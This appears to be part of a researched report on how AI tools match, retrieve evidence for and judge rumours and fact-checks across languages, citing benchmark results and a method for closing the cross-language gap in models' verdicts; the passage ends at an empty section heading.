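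Text searches also miss claims that appear only in an image or video. This was true of about 13 per cent of the claims in a sample of MultiClaim pairs.

### Confirming the match

A language model can confirm a match by reading the post together with each candidate and answering yes or no. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains why the charity will ask a model whether two claims mean essentially the same thing but never whether a claim is true. The first question needs no outside knowledge because the model is given both texts.

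For *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues had people label 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks in 20 languages to test the matching step. The labellers judged only 16 per cent of the pairs relevant, and they agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The 2026 study ran six open models on the same pairs and scored them by macro-F1, which here weights relevant and irrelevant pairs equally. A model that always answered "no" would be right 84 per cent of the time but score only about 46 out of 100. The researchers also translated the instructions into each language to see whether the models followed them as well as English ones. The best overall result came from Qwen3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with English instructions to reason step by step.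 The table gives its scores for pairs in a single language.

| Language of post and check | English instructions | Instructions in that language |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Hindi | 88.9 | 86.0 |
| Burmese | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Korean | 85.0 | 75.5 |
| English | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Polish | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 76.7 | 73.6 |

English scored in the middle, below 12 of the other 19 languages, and the lowest scores were in Serbo-Croatian, Polish and Czech. Small gaps mean little because each language had different posts, some harder than others. Writing the instructions in the language of the posts instead of English had a clearer effect. On average across the six models, it lowered scores by 14 to 15 points for Burmese and about 8 for Korean, and raised them by about 4 for Dutch and German. For more than 9 per cent of the pairs with Burmese instructions, the researchers could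 not extract a yes or no from the output. A newsroom working in Burmese would do better to write its instructions in English and leave the posts in Burmese.

Matching was harder when the post and the fact-check were in different languages, especially if neither was in English. With English instructions, Qwen3 14B averaged 84 on the nine combinations that included English and 73 on the eleven that did not. The lowest score, 64, was for Burmese posts and Malay fact-checks. Matching may therefore work less well for neighbouring countries that hope to share checks directly than it does against a large English archive.

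The models' most common mistake, as in the reservoir example, was to accept a fact-check just because it concerned the same topic. Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 420 errors from the 2025 tests and found this mistake in about 65 per cent of them. Confirmation still improves on the search alone. In the 2026 study, adding the smaller Qwen3 model raised the share of posts with a correct first answer from 38.8 to 63.1 per cent, although Llama 3.1 8B added almost nothing. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

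### Whether to translate into English first

In 2023, Pikuliak and colleagues found that machine-translating text into English made it easier to match claims to earlier fact-checks. English models given the translations reached a success at 10 of 0.83 when the claim and fact-check were in the same language and 0.56 when they were in different languages, compared with 0.70 and 0.22 for models given the original text.

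By 2025, translation gave almost no advantage in the search step. Two of the competition's leading teams scored 0.938 on same-language matching, although one translated everything and the other translated nothing. On cross-language matching, the team that did not translate scored slightly higher (0.825 against 0.810). Translation still helped the models that confirm matches. In 2025 tests by Vykopal and colleagues, it raised the average same-language score of small models from 66.7 to 71.3 and of large models from 74.1 to 76.9, with the greatest benefit for low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. But Command R+, which was trained on 23 languages, did best on the original text.

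Translation can also remove information. Pikuliak and colleagues give the example of a post that reads, in English, "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18." The translation doesn't show which country is meant, but the original is in Bengali, which points to Bangladesh. In the reservoir message, a translator would have to choose between "poisoned" and "spoiled", and the wrong choice would send the search towards hoaxes about poison. The method also needs a system that translates the language well, and the languages that most need help are the least likely to have one. Where one exists, it makes sense to run both versions on a few dozen local posts and compare the results.

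### Tools that fact-checkers use

Full Fact's work in Arabic is the best-documented case of time saved. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 25 members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network used Full Fact's tools to monitor media and find claims, and 15 completed surveys before and after the pilot. *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 said the tools made their work significantly faster, and 13 could monitor more outlets. Before the pilot, one organisation spent less than an hour a day on monitoring. Afterwards, eight could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour. Twelve could check speeches as they happened, including seven that could not before.

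The supplier produced these figures from users' own estimates, without a comparison group. At least ten organisations that used the tools did not complete both surveys, and they may have found the tools less helpful. The tools supported a modest output of more than 145 published checks over four months, or between one and two per organisation per month. One likely reason is that testing the claims against evidence took as long as before. Members lost access in 2025 after a funding cut.

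Full Fact's tools work in three languages. Full Fact (2024) counted 45 organisations in 26 countries that used them that year, fifteen of them in Africa. Malian or Ethiopian checkers might use the tools to follow national news in a major language, but would still have to listen to local radio themselves.

Meedan, a technology nonprofit, covers more languages because its software starts with what people send in. Meedan's *Check* lists 58 tiplines in 34 languages and dialects for 2025, with 143,631 users in total, or about 2,500 per tipline. The tiplines run on WhatsApp, Messenger, Telegram, LINE and Viber.

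Meedan's *Insights from 5,700 fact-checks on the WhatsApp Business API* describes a system for checking doubtful messages that people forward on WhatsApp. When someone forwards a message, an automated assistant replies with a menu in their language. The software groups the message with others that make the same claim, and staff decide which claims to deal with first. Once they have published a check, the system can send it to everyone who asked about that claim. According to Meedan, if an existing check closely matches the message, the person gets it immediately.

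Meedan developed its matching model with Indian languages in mind and tested it mainly on pairs in the same language. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tackling misinformation one algorithm at a time* describes an early user, a group of Indian fact-checkers running WhatsApp tiplines. Automatic replies make a wrong match more serious because no fact-checker sees the match before the reply is sent. A family that asked about the reservoir and received a report that the bottled-water story is a hoax might well conclude that the tap water was safe. Raising the similarity score required for an automatic reply would prevent some of these errors, but more people would have to wait for a person to answer.

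Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Buenos Aires, built its own system, Chequeabot, in 2018 to automate part of the checking process. Organisations elsewhere in Latin America use it too. Chequeado rebuilt the system in 2025 and shared its tools that year with 38 organisations in six countries. Factchequeado (2023), which checks Spanish-language claims in the United States, adopted Chequeabot with support from the NYC Media Lab. Sharing a tool is much easier when its users share a language, and Spanish speakers across two continents can reuse work that a Quechua or Guaraní newsroom would have to redo. Chequeado's account of 2025 does not report how many hours the tools saved.

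### Claims that nobody has checked

Matching spreads existing fact-checks but does not help with claims nobody has checked. The benchmarks for the search step don't reflect this limit, because every post in MultiClaim has at least one fact-check by design. A success rate of 0.86 therefore applies only to posts that already have a fact-check.

When no earlier check of a claim exists, the search still returns the ten nearest candidates, and a confirming model has to reject them all. Suppose the model wrongly accepts one irrelevant candidate in 20, and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of the ten is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Tests of matching tools therefore need to include claims with no existing check.

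The candidates are also likely to be about the subjects fact-checkers have covered most. In the 2026 study by Vykopal and colleagues, Covid-19 and vaccines were the subject of 23.0 per cent of the posts but 49.5 per cent of the fact-checks the search returned. Domestic politics made up 22.4 per cent of the posts and 8.7 per cent of the results. Some of the errors came from a scrap of web-page code in the archive, which appeared among the top 20 results 159 times. Deleting such entries takes almost no effort, but correcting the imbalance of topics would take more checks on neglected subjects.

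The share of false claims that a matching tool can answer is roughly the share already checked multiplied by the tool's success rate. In the Indian village where Garimella and colleagues collected viral WhatsApp messages, 38 per cent of the false posts already had a check. A tool with a success rate of 0.86 would find checks for about 33 per cent of the false posts, and a perfect tool would find them for 38 per cent.

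The invented district has less to gain. Residents could find and read four of the six checks on its 40 doubtful claims, so a perfect tool that delivered the other two in the local language would raise the coverage rate from 10 to 15 per cent. Someone would have to look for evidence on the remaining 34 claims, except any that an organisation elsewhere had already checked.

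## Finding evidence where little has been written

Some AI systems try to check claims that nobody has checked before, such as the remaining 34 in the invented district. They search for documents to use as evidence, a step called retrieval, then judge each claim against what they find.

### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a resident gives the reservoir rumour to one of these systems on Monday at noon. A language model turns the message into search queries, such as the district's name with "reservoir" and "poisoned". A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each query. The system splits the pages into passages and keeps the few that seem closest to the claim. A model then compares the claim with those passages and classifies them as supporting it, refuting it or not settling it. Some systems, usually called agents, search again if the first results seem insufficient.

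The ranking determines which text the model receives. The simplest method, TF-IDF, counts shared words, as the older matching tools do, but gives rare words more weight. In an archive of 10,000 pages, "water" might appear on 1,000 and "reservoir" on 10. The base-10 logarithms of 10,000/1,000 and 10,000/10 give these words weights of 1 and 3, so a mention of "reservoir" adds three times as much to a page's score as a mention of "water". The local language's word for reservoir adds nothing. Systems that compare meanings, as the newer matching tools do, can find a page that uses that word if their model has learned enough of the language.

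In the district, evidence about the failed pump might be in a paper log at the utility, a bulletin on community radio, or an article on a small website in the local language.

| Stage | Paper log | Radio bulletin | Article in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing queries | Queries can mention a pump, but no page will match | Queries can name the station, if the model has come across it | Queries in the national language share few words with the article |
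| Searching | Finds nothing | Finds the station's programme schedule at best | Finds the article only if the search engine covers the site |
| Selecting passages | Keeps passages about other reservoirs | Keeps passages about other reservoirs | May prefer a passage in a better-known language |
| Judging | Should answer "not enough evidence" | Should answer "not enough evidence" | May read "spoiled" as "poisoned" |

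Better software could fix most of the last column. It can't fix the other two until someone photographs the log or transcribes the bulletin.

Some of the languages in the last column are widely spoken. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of Namibian households spoke an Oshiwambo dialect at home in the 2011 census, yet Google Translate does not offer Oshiwambo. The leading AI models produce plausible text in it, but nobody had measured its quality. A resident could therefore get fluent queries that no Oshiwambo speaker would write.

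### When the search returns the wrong pages

For a poorly documented place, a search is likely to return passages on the right topic about somewhere else. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) measured how much poor evidence harms a strong model. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking sites had already checked, and on 55 claims from social media posts about the climate. They tested each claim under four conditions, with the same prompt in all but the one that let the model ask for a second search.

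| Evidence given to the model | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Climate posts (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 right (81.0%) | 38 right (69.1%) |
| Passages from one TF-IDF search | 24 right (38.1%) | 33 right (60.0%) |
| Passages from up to two searches | 30 right (47.6%) | 31 right (56.4%) |
| Evidence that people had selected | 55 right (87.3%) | 39 right (70.9%) |

On AVeriTeC, the model did far worse with the search results than with no evidence. The search was weak. In the researchers' wider tests, TF-IDF ranked only about 13 per cent of the relevant AVeriTeC evidence in its top five results. The sample is small, but a drop of 27 right answers out of 63 is too large to be due to chance. The difference between 51 and 55 could easily be chance, especially since two AI reviewers attributed 38 per cent of a sample of apparent errors to mistaken or debatable labels.

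The 81 per cent figure is the least likely to apply to a new rumour. AVeriTeC dates from 2023, so Claude's training data probably contained articles about many of the dataset's claims, whereas no article about the reservoir existed on Monday.

A weak search can help. On the larger AVeriTeC test set, a similar keyword search raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 64.0 to 70.8 per cent. Claude may have followed the instruction to judge from the evidence more strictly than Llama did and answered "not enough evidence", which the test marks wrong when the claim has a settled verdict. For a family deciding whether to drink the water, that mistake is less dangerous than a confident wrong answer.

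Letting the model search again helped only a little. It searched again on 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and labelled the other 47 without a second search. At least 17 of those 47 labels were wrong, since it got only 30 right in total. Because commercial search engines are much better than TF-IDF, the 38 per cent is closer to what a tool might achieve where the right page does not exist than to what a commercial tool would achieve in general.

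*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) compares how accurately three models judge statements from different parts of the world. The researchers collected 600 statements from 2017 to 2023, 100 from each of six regions. Half were false claims that the news agency AFP had checked, and half were true statements from prominent news outlets in each region. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear" in three situations: with the statement alone, with a Wikipedia lookup tool, and with the article the statement came from. The table shows overall accuracy, with the gap between the Global North and the Global South in brackets. The researchers counted Asia-Pacific as part of the North.

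| Model | Statement alone | With Wikipedia | With the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% (19.3 points) | 32.8% (19.0 points) | 98.7% (2.0 points) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% (14.3 points) | 48.5% (29.0 points) | 98.7% (0.7 points) |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.2% (13.7 points) | 80.2% (16.3 points) | 99.0% (1.3 points) |

Wikipedia widened the gap for two of the three models. Africa had the lowest scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy there fell from 66 per cent alone to 24 per cent with Wikipedia. But the study counted every "unclear" as an error, and most of the drop came from those answers. GPT-4o answered "unclear" to 184 statements alone and to 396 with Wikipedia. Its "true" or "false" answers were right about 94 per cent of the time alone and 97 per cent with Wikipedia, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were right 92 per cent of the time in both cases. Access to Wikipedia made these two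 models answer "unclear" more often without making their definite answers less accurate, and they gave that answer most often about the places Wikipedia covers least. Residents of those places therefore get fewer wrong answers than the accuracy scores suggest, though the models also give them fewer definite answers.

An encyclopedia is a poor source for this work, as one of the searches shows. To check quotes attributed to Vladimir Putin about "rich Africans", GPT-4o looked on his page for a "Controversies" section and then one called "Racism and xenophobia". Neither existed, so it ended up reading "Public image". It then correctly answered "false", though a general section on Putin's image is unlikely to mention one invented quote.

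The near-perfect scores with the article also need careful interpretation, because for false statements the article was AFP's own fact-check, which gives the verdict. The scores show that models can read a finished fact-check, but they are little evidence of how well a model would judge a laboratory report or a hospital's admissions records. All three models date from 2024.

### What live web search adds

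Searching the whole web works better than searching an encyclopedia. Singh and colleagues ran ten models, three of which could search the web, on their test built from community notes. The test covers English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. The table gives their macro-F1, which weights true and false claims equally, on 3,578 of the most recent claims.

| Model | Direct answer | With extra reasoning | With web search |
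|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

All three did best with search, and even the weakest of them with search beat every model without it. Grok 4.3 with search scored 86.1 on English politics and 80.2 on Spanish politics. Scores were higher in Japanese, at 88.5 on politics and 92.5 on finance. But all five languages in the test have large news industries that publish online. The test includes no low-resource languages because they have too few published notes to build a test from.

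The claims were also easier to search for than a forwarded voice message, because the researchers rewrote each one to include the names, dates and places needed to check it. The claims came from 2025 posts that already had a published note, so a later search could turn up the note or news coverage of the dispute.

Other tests differ on how much search helps. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy on claims by 27 to 42 points. In *WildSEEK* (2026), it did not meaningfully improve the factual accuracy of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is probably because WildSEEK tests a broad mix of information-seeking questions, many of which a model can answer from its training data, and search matters more for recent or obscure claims. Local rumours are usually both recent and obscure, so the larger gain is a better guide to how much search helps with them, if a relevant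 page exists.

A model can find a relevant page and still answer without reading it. *Retrieved but Not Read* tested seven model set-ups on the same stored search results. The set-ups answered between 2.6 and 76.0 per cent of questions from the short extracts in the results list, without opening any page. Those answers were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model opened a page and cited it. An outdated answer could matter in the district, where the top result might be last year's notice that the water is safe.

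Local subjects are harder still. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) contains 14,782 questions about 526 American counties, drawn from census tables, local news and local Reddit forums. The best of 13 models answered 56.8 per cent of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5 per cent on the numerical questions. Search raised accuracy by 13.6 per cent for Gemini and lowered it by 11.4 per cent for the GPT models. Gao and colleagues observe that search engines seldom fully index small local outlets, county newsletters and municipal reports. Newer models would probably score higher, but their searches would still miss sources that are not indexed.

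LocalBench tests question answering, so it does not show how well models reject false claims. There seems to be no published test of how well current frontier models check local rumours with live search. The closest is a test that uses obscure questions in several languages, described below.

### When the evidence is in another language

Places with few documents often have languages that software handles badly, which makes it hard to tell the two problems apart. To separate them, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, took difficult English questions and a fixed archive that contained the answers. They changed only the language of the evidence, using GPT-5.4 to translate it into 11 languages. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, searched the archive for answers and then, as a comparison, received the right documents directly. Each language had 69 or 70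 questions.

| Language of the evidence | Right when searching | Right when given the documents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| French | 26.1% | 97.1% |
| Swahili | 17.4% | 89.9% |
| Wolof | 14.5% | 87.0% |
| Yoruba | 7.2% | 94.2% |
| Zulu | 4.3% | 78.3% |
| Japanese | 4.3% | 73.9% |

With evidence in Yoruba, the model answered 65 of 69 questions when it had the documents and 5 when it had to find them. Across the four African languages the averages were 87.3 and 10.9 per cent, so nearly all the loss came from the search. The model did as badly with evidence in Japanese as in Zulu, so the amount of text in a language does not fully explain the loss. Stronger models lose less, but still a lot. With the best search method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 64.7 per cent on the English archive to 42.3 per cent when the evidence was in other languages, and with keyword search it fell from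 45.1 to 17.5 per cent.

These results are probably too favourable to the African languages, because every English document in the translated archive also existed in Yoruba or Wolof. Most of those documents would not be available in either language on the real web.

*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is a test containing more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, including Hausa, Oromo, Twi and Wolof. For claims about culture and news, the team could use Wikipedia and news articles written in each language, but they lacked suitable health documents in the African languages. They therefore chose 93 World Health Organization documents, which already existed in five of the ten languages, and paid people to translate them into the other five.

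Azime and colleagues then scored search methods from 0 to 1 on how near the top they ranked the right documents. On culture and news, the method that did best in the African languages averaged 0.53 there and 0.74 in English. Scores fell by roughly 50 to 70 per cent when the methods also had to find health documents in languages other than the claim's. A person who asks in Twi is therefore likely to miss a document in Hausa or English that answers the question.

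Results are better within one language. Once the software had the right article on culture or news, keyword search picked out the relevant sentences about as well in Shona (0.80) as in English (0.75). It also had the best average across the ten African languages, ahead of the newer methods that compare meanings. A newsroom with an archive in its own language could start with keyword search, which is cheap.

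The strongest current evidence on live search comes from *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 questions that each require clues from at least two languages. For example, the answer to one question is the town of Čelinac, and its two clues involve a church named only in French in the researchers' database and a man named only in Serbian. Ten leading models answered the questions using Google search, and their accuracy ranged from 33.8 per cent (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) to 69.7 per cent (Claude Opus 4.8).

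About two thirds of the errors that the researchers could classify happened because the model never searched in all the languages it needed. In 37.8 per cent of the classified errors, it searched in some of the right languages and stopped. In 22.2 per cent it switched to the wrong language, and in only 5.8 per cent it stayed in English or the language of the question. Someone checking a rumour in a known place has an advantage because they can tell the system which languages the local outlets use. Whether that instruction is enough is untested, and in CocoonBench even models that had searched in the right languages often failed to put the clues together.

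These questions are puzzles built from a database, and their answers exist online by design. A score of nearly 70 per cent shows that a good model can now find scattered and obscure facts, but not how often the facts about a particular district are online.

### When the evidence is wrong

Where little has been written, only one document may bear on a claim, so no other source can expose its errors. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested how models handle incomplete or false evidence, using 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a published fact-check, from which a model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways: deleting sentences at random, deleting the most relevant ones, replacing sentences with unrelated text, and changing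 details in the most relevant ones. Each kind of damage affected 40 or 70 per cent of the sentences in question.

Changing details in the evidence reduced accuracy the most. With intact English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict on 80.0 per cent of claims. Deleting the most relevant sentences at the 40 per cent level lowered this to 55.8 per cent, while changing details lowered it to 22.1 per cent at the lower level and 16.8 per cent at the higher. In German, changing details lowered accuracy from 70.5 per cent to 30.5 and 24.2 per cent respectively.

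| Model, with intact evidence | English | German | Greek | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 70.5% | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 63.7% | 46.8% | 34.2% |

Both models did much worse in Greek and Romanian than in English, even when given good evidence, because of problems in the verdict step. Machine translation into English raised Llama's score to 64.2 per cent for Greek and 50.5 per cent for Romanian, both still well below its score for English.

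The study has serious limits. The two models are small and date from 2024. Nearly all the English and Romanian claims were false, so a model that always answered "refuted" would have looked excellent. The result for changed details is also partly to be expected, because a model that judges by a document will accept a false claim if someone edits the document to support it. A human checker would look for a second source or telephone the person who wrote the first. In Karachi, for example, the water board's denial of the poisoning rumour came before its laboratory results, so a system that searched that afternoon would have found only the denial.

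### Can search replace local checkers?

If web search keeps improving, a community without reporters or fact-checkers might not need them to find evidence. Much of what local reporters used to look up, such as council minutes, court records and water tests, is now online in many places, and a model can read it in a minute for a town that no newsroom covers. CocoonBench suggests that the best models can find facts that few people would have the patience or language skills to look for. Published fact-checks may also matter less than expected. Singh and colleagues gave the three searching models the links that community-note writers had cited, which added only 1.5 points for GPT-5-nano and 2.0 for Grok 4.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Evidently the models had already found most of what they needed.

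The opposing argument is that the searches succeed because someone has already checked the claims. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which is harder than judging a claim true or false. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately and Google's hardly at all. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles instead, the best set-up reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without them. Models that searched the web also cited PolitiFact most often, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN.

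The Stanford result overstates the dependence, because the claims came from PolitiFact and its articles were therefore the best match for them. The models in Singh and colleagues' test also relied somewhat on local publishers. For Japanese politics, GPT-5-nano drew on the Japan Fact-check Center and the health ministry, and Grok 4.3 on the newspapers Sankei and Nikkei. Singh and colleagues also point out that once a claim has a helpful note, people have already done most of the verification.

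None of these studies directly tested how much of a model's accuracy comes from the work of fact-checkers and local outlets. That would require running the same model twice on a few hundred local claims, once with the whole web and once with those sources blocked, and comparing the results. Nearly all the claims in these studies also came from published material, such as fact-checks, community notes or news articles. Choosing claims this way excludes those that matter most here, the ones nobody has written about.

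On the present evidence, search can replace only the looking-up part of a checker's work, and only where the records are online. In the invented district, the evidence was a water sample, a pump log and an engineer who referred the caller to the ministry. People other than journalists could write such things down. If a utility posted its test results, or a radio station put its bulletins online as text, a search system would have something to find. But somebody local has to do it, and in many places only the local newspaper did so regularly.

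Suppose that online records could settle 10 of the district's 34 unchecked claims, and that the system finds the right record for 5 of these, reads 4 of the records correctly and answers in the local language. If residents can also read all 6 existing checks, they have answers to 10 of 40 claims, a coverage rate of 25 per cent. The system should report when it finds no useful record, as with 29 of the unchecked claims. If it instead gives a verdict on one in four of those, residents receive about seven unsupported verdicts along with the four sound ones, with no easy way to tell them apart.

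## Reaching a verdict in different languages

After searching, a system still has to decide whether the claim is true. Suppose a resident of the invented district asks, in the local language, whether boiling water kills cholera bacteria. Thousands of English pages answer that question, so almost any model would get it right in English, but the same model might get it wrong in the resident's language. The language gap is this difference between a model's results in the two languages.

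### How researchers score a verdict

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims a model judges correctly. As in the tests of claim matching, it can mislead if the model leans towards one answer. Fact-checkers mostly publish checks of false claims. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, collected 137,393 checked claims with a clear rating, and 91 per cent of them were false.

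A model's lean can also change with the language. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by replacing one of the two things the fact connects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the statements in eight languages, and five models judged them. The table shows the share of statements that each of four of these models judged correctly. For false statements, the share is averaged across the four kinds.

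| Model | True statements, English | False statements, English | True statements, Korean | False statements, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 72% | 88% | 27% |
| Mistral Nemo | 79% | 75% | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 84% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 84% | 67% | 84% |

Llama accepted nearly three quarters of the false statements in Korean, but a newsroom that tested it only on true statements would conclude that it worked better in Korean than in English. If 90 of every 100 messages to a Korean tipline were false, Llama would accept about 66 of the false ones. Qwen3 instead rejected most of the true statements. Gemini's results hardly changed between languages, though it had an advantage because it wrote the statements.

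Another measure, AUROC, is unaffected by a constant lean. It uses the strength of a model's preference for "true" over "false" instead of the answer itself. Suppose a model gives two true claims scores of 3 and 1, and two false claims scores of 2 and −1. The true claim has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false claim, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A lean that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But residents see only the model's answer, so a model can have a good AUROC in their language and still tell them that most rumours are true.

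### Two causes of a language gap

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers revise in turn. A component called the output head then converts the final activations into a score for every word that could come next. Researchers can treat the score for "TRUE" minus the score for "FALSE" as the model's verdict.

A wrong verdict can therefore have two causes. The model may lack the fact, or fail to recognise it in that language, so its activations do not separate the true claim from the false one. Or the activations may separate them in a way that the output head does not use. More knowledge would fix the first problem, but the second may need only a small adjustment.

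Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, measured both. They gave eight open models the same 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Each model had to answer with one word. They used 750 claims to develop their method and the other 750 to test it. The table gives AUROC on the test claims. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

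| Model | English | Average of the other seven languages | Gap | Gap after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.116 | 0.028 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.006 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
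| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.014 | −0.003 |
| Average | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 | 0.011 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. Llama-3B scored 0.851 in German, almost the same as in English, but 0.669 in Turkish and 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing. The DeepSeek row may be unreliable, because the paper's separate figures for the seven languages average 0.830. If those figures are right, DeepSeek's gap is 0.045.

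To test whether the models' activations contained information missing from their verdicts, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and bypasses the output head. They trained it on the 750 development claims, with their correct answers, and then ran it on the test claims. For Llama-3B in Arabic, where the model's own verdicts were nearly worthless, the probe scored 0.871.

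| Average of eight models | English | Other seven languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Lost between the two | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

Slightly more than half of the 0.046 gap (0.026) is information that the activations do not contain. The rest (0.021) is information that they contain but the output head does not use. Some figures differ by 0.001 because of rounding.

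This split is only as reliable as the probe. Two thirds of the claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, and the probe was trained on the same kinds of claims it later judged. It may have learned patterns specific to those kinds of claims, in which case the models know less than the probe's results suggest.

A software fault can also look like a model's weakness in a language. In early runs of DeepSeek-67B, the program that splits text into pieces for the model discarded Arabic, Chinese and Russian characters, so the model received the same empty question every time. The model scored 0.501 in Chinese with the faulty program and 0.855 with a working version. Anyone who finds that a tool is guessing in a particular script should first check that the text is reaching the model.

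### Repairing the failure of expression

Ahmad and colleagues' repair, called RoSh, shifts and rotates a claim's activation so that it resembles the activation of the same claim in English:

h′ = (h − μ_local) R + μ_English

Here h is the activation for a claim in the other language, and the two μ's are the average activations over the development claims in each language. R is a rotation, which turns a cloud of points without stretching it. The researchers choose the R that brings the claims as close as possible to their English versions. If the rows of A and B are the activations in the other language and in English, with each language's average subtracted, then R minimizes ‖AR − B‖. This problem has an exact solution that requires no training. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix AᵀB into three parts, UΣVᵀ, and R is UVᵀ.

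The paper illustrates this with activations of only three numbers and an output head that uses only the first of them.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its average (5, 5, 0) | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
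| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English the true claims score 2 and the false ones −2, so the AUROC is 1. In Arabic the true claims score 4 and 6, and so do the false ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. But the information is still there, because the second number is 7 for both true claims and 3 for both false ones. Subtracting the average does not help by itself, since the first numbers are then −1 and 1 for both kinds of claim. A quarter-turn moves the useful second number into first place, and each Arabic claim lands exactly on its English counterpart. (The English average is zero here, so adding it changes nothing.)

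Real activations have between 3,072 and 8,192 numbers, and RoSh applies the formula at three layers, chosen separately for each language. It closed 75 per cent of the gap on average. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and Mistral-7B's Portuguese score rose from 0.646 to 0.896, above its English score. Mistral-7B's Arabic score rose only from 0.585 to 0.674. When the researchers paired each claim with the wrong English claim before computing the rotation, the average fell to 0.621, far below the unrepaired models' 0.820 in that comparison. The gain therefore depends on the correspondence between the languages, not on disturbing the model in some general way.

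The gains look smaller when measured by verdicts. Accuracy in the seven languages rose from 72.7 to 75.7 per cent. Of the claims a model judged correctly in English, the share it got wrong in another language fell from 15.7 to 12.3 per cent.

The study did not test the most capable models available or any low-resource language, since all seven of the other languages have a great deal of digital text. In a language such as Bambara or Wolof, missing knowledge could account for much more of the gap, and a rotation cannot supply facts that a model never learned. The paper describes its claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but its list of templates contains only encyclopedic statements, such as one about whether Croatia borders Bulgaria. Software also inserted names into Polish sentences without the required endings, so part of the Polish gap may come from ungrammatical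 translations. The models could answer with only one word, so the results may not apply to a model that reasons before it answers.

A university could try the repair on an open model for a neglected language. It would need about 750 statements in both languages, or 25 hours of translation at two minutes each. To choose the layers, it would also need the correct answer for each statement. Outsiders cannot use the method on a commercial chatbot because the company does not give them access to the activations.

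### Wrong answers and missing answers

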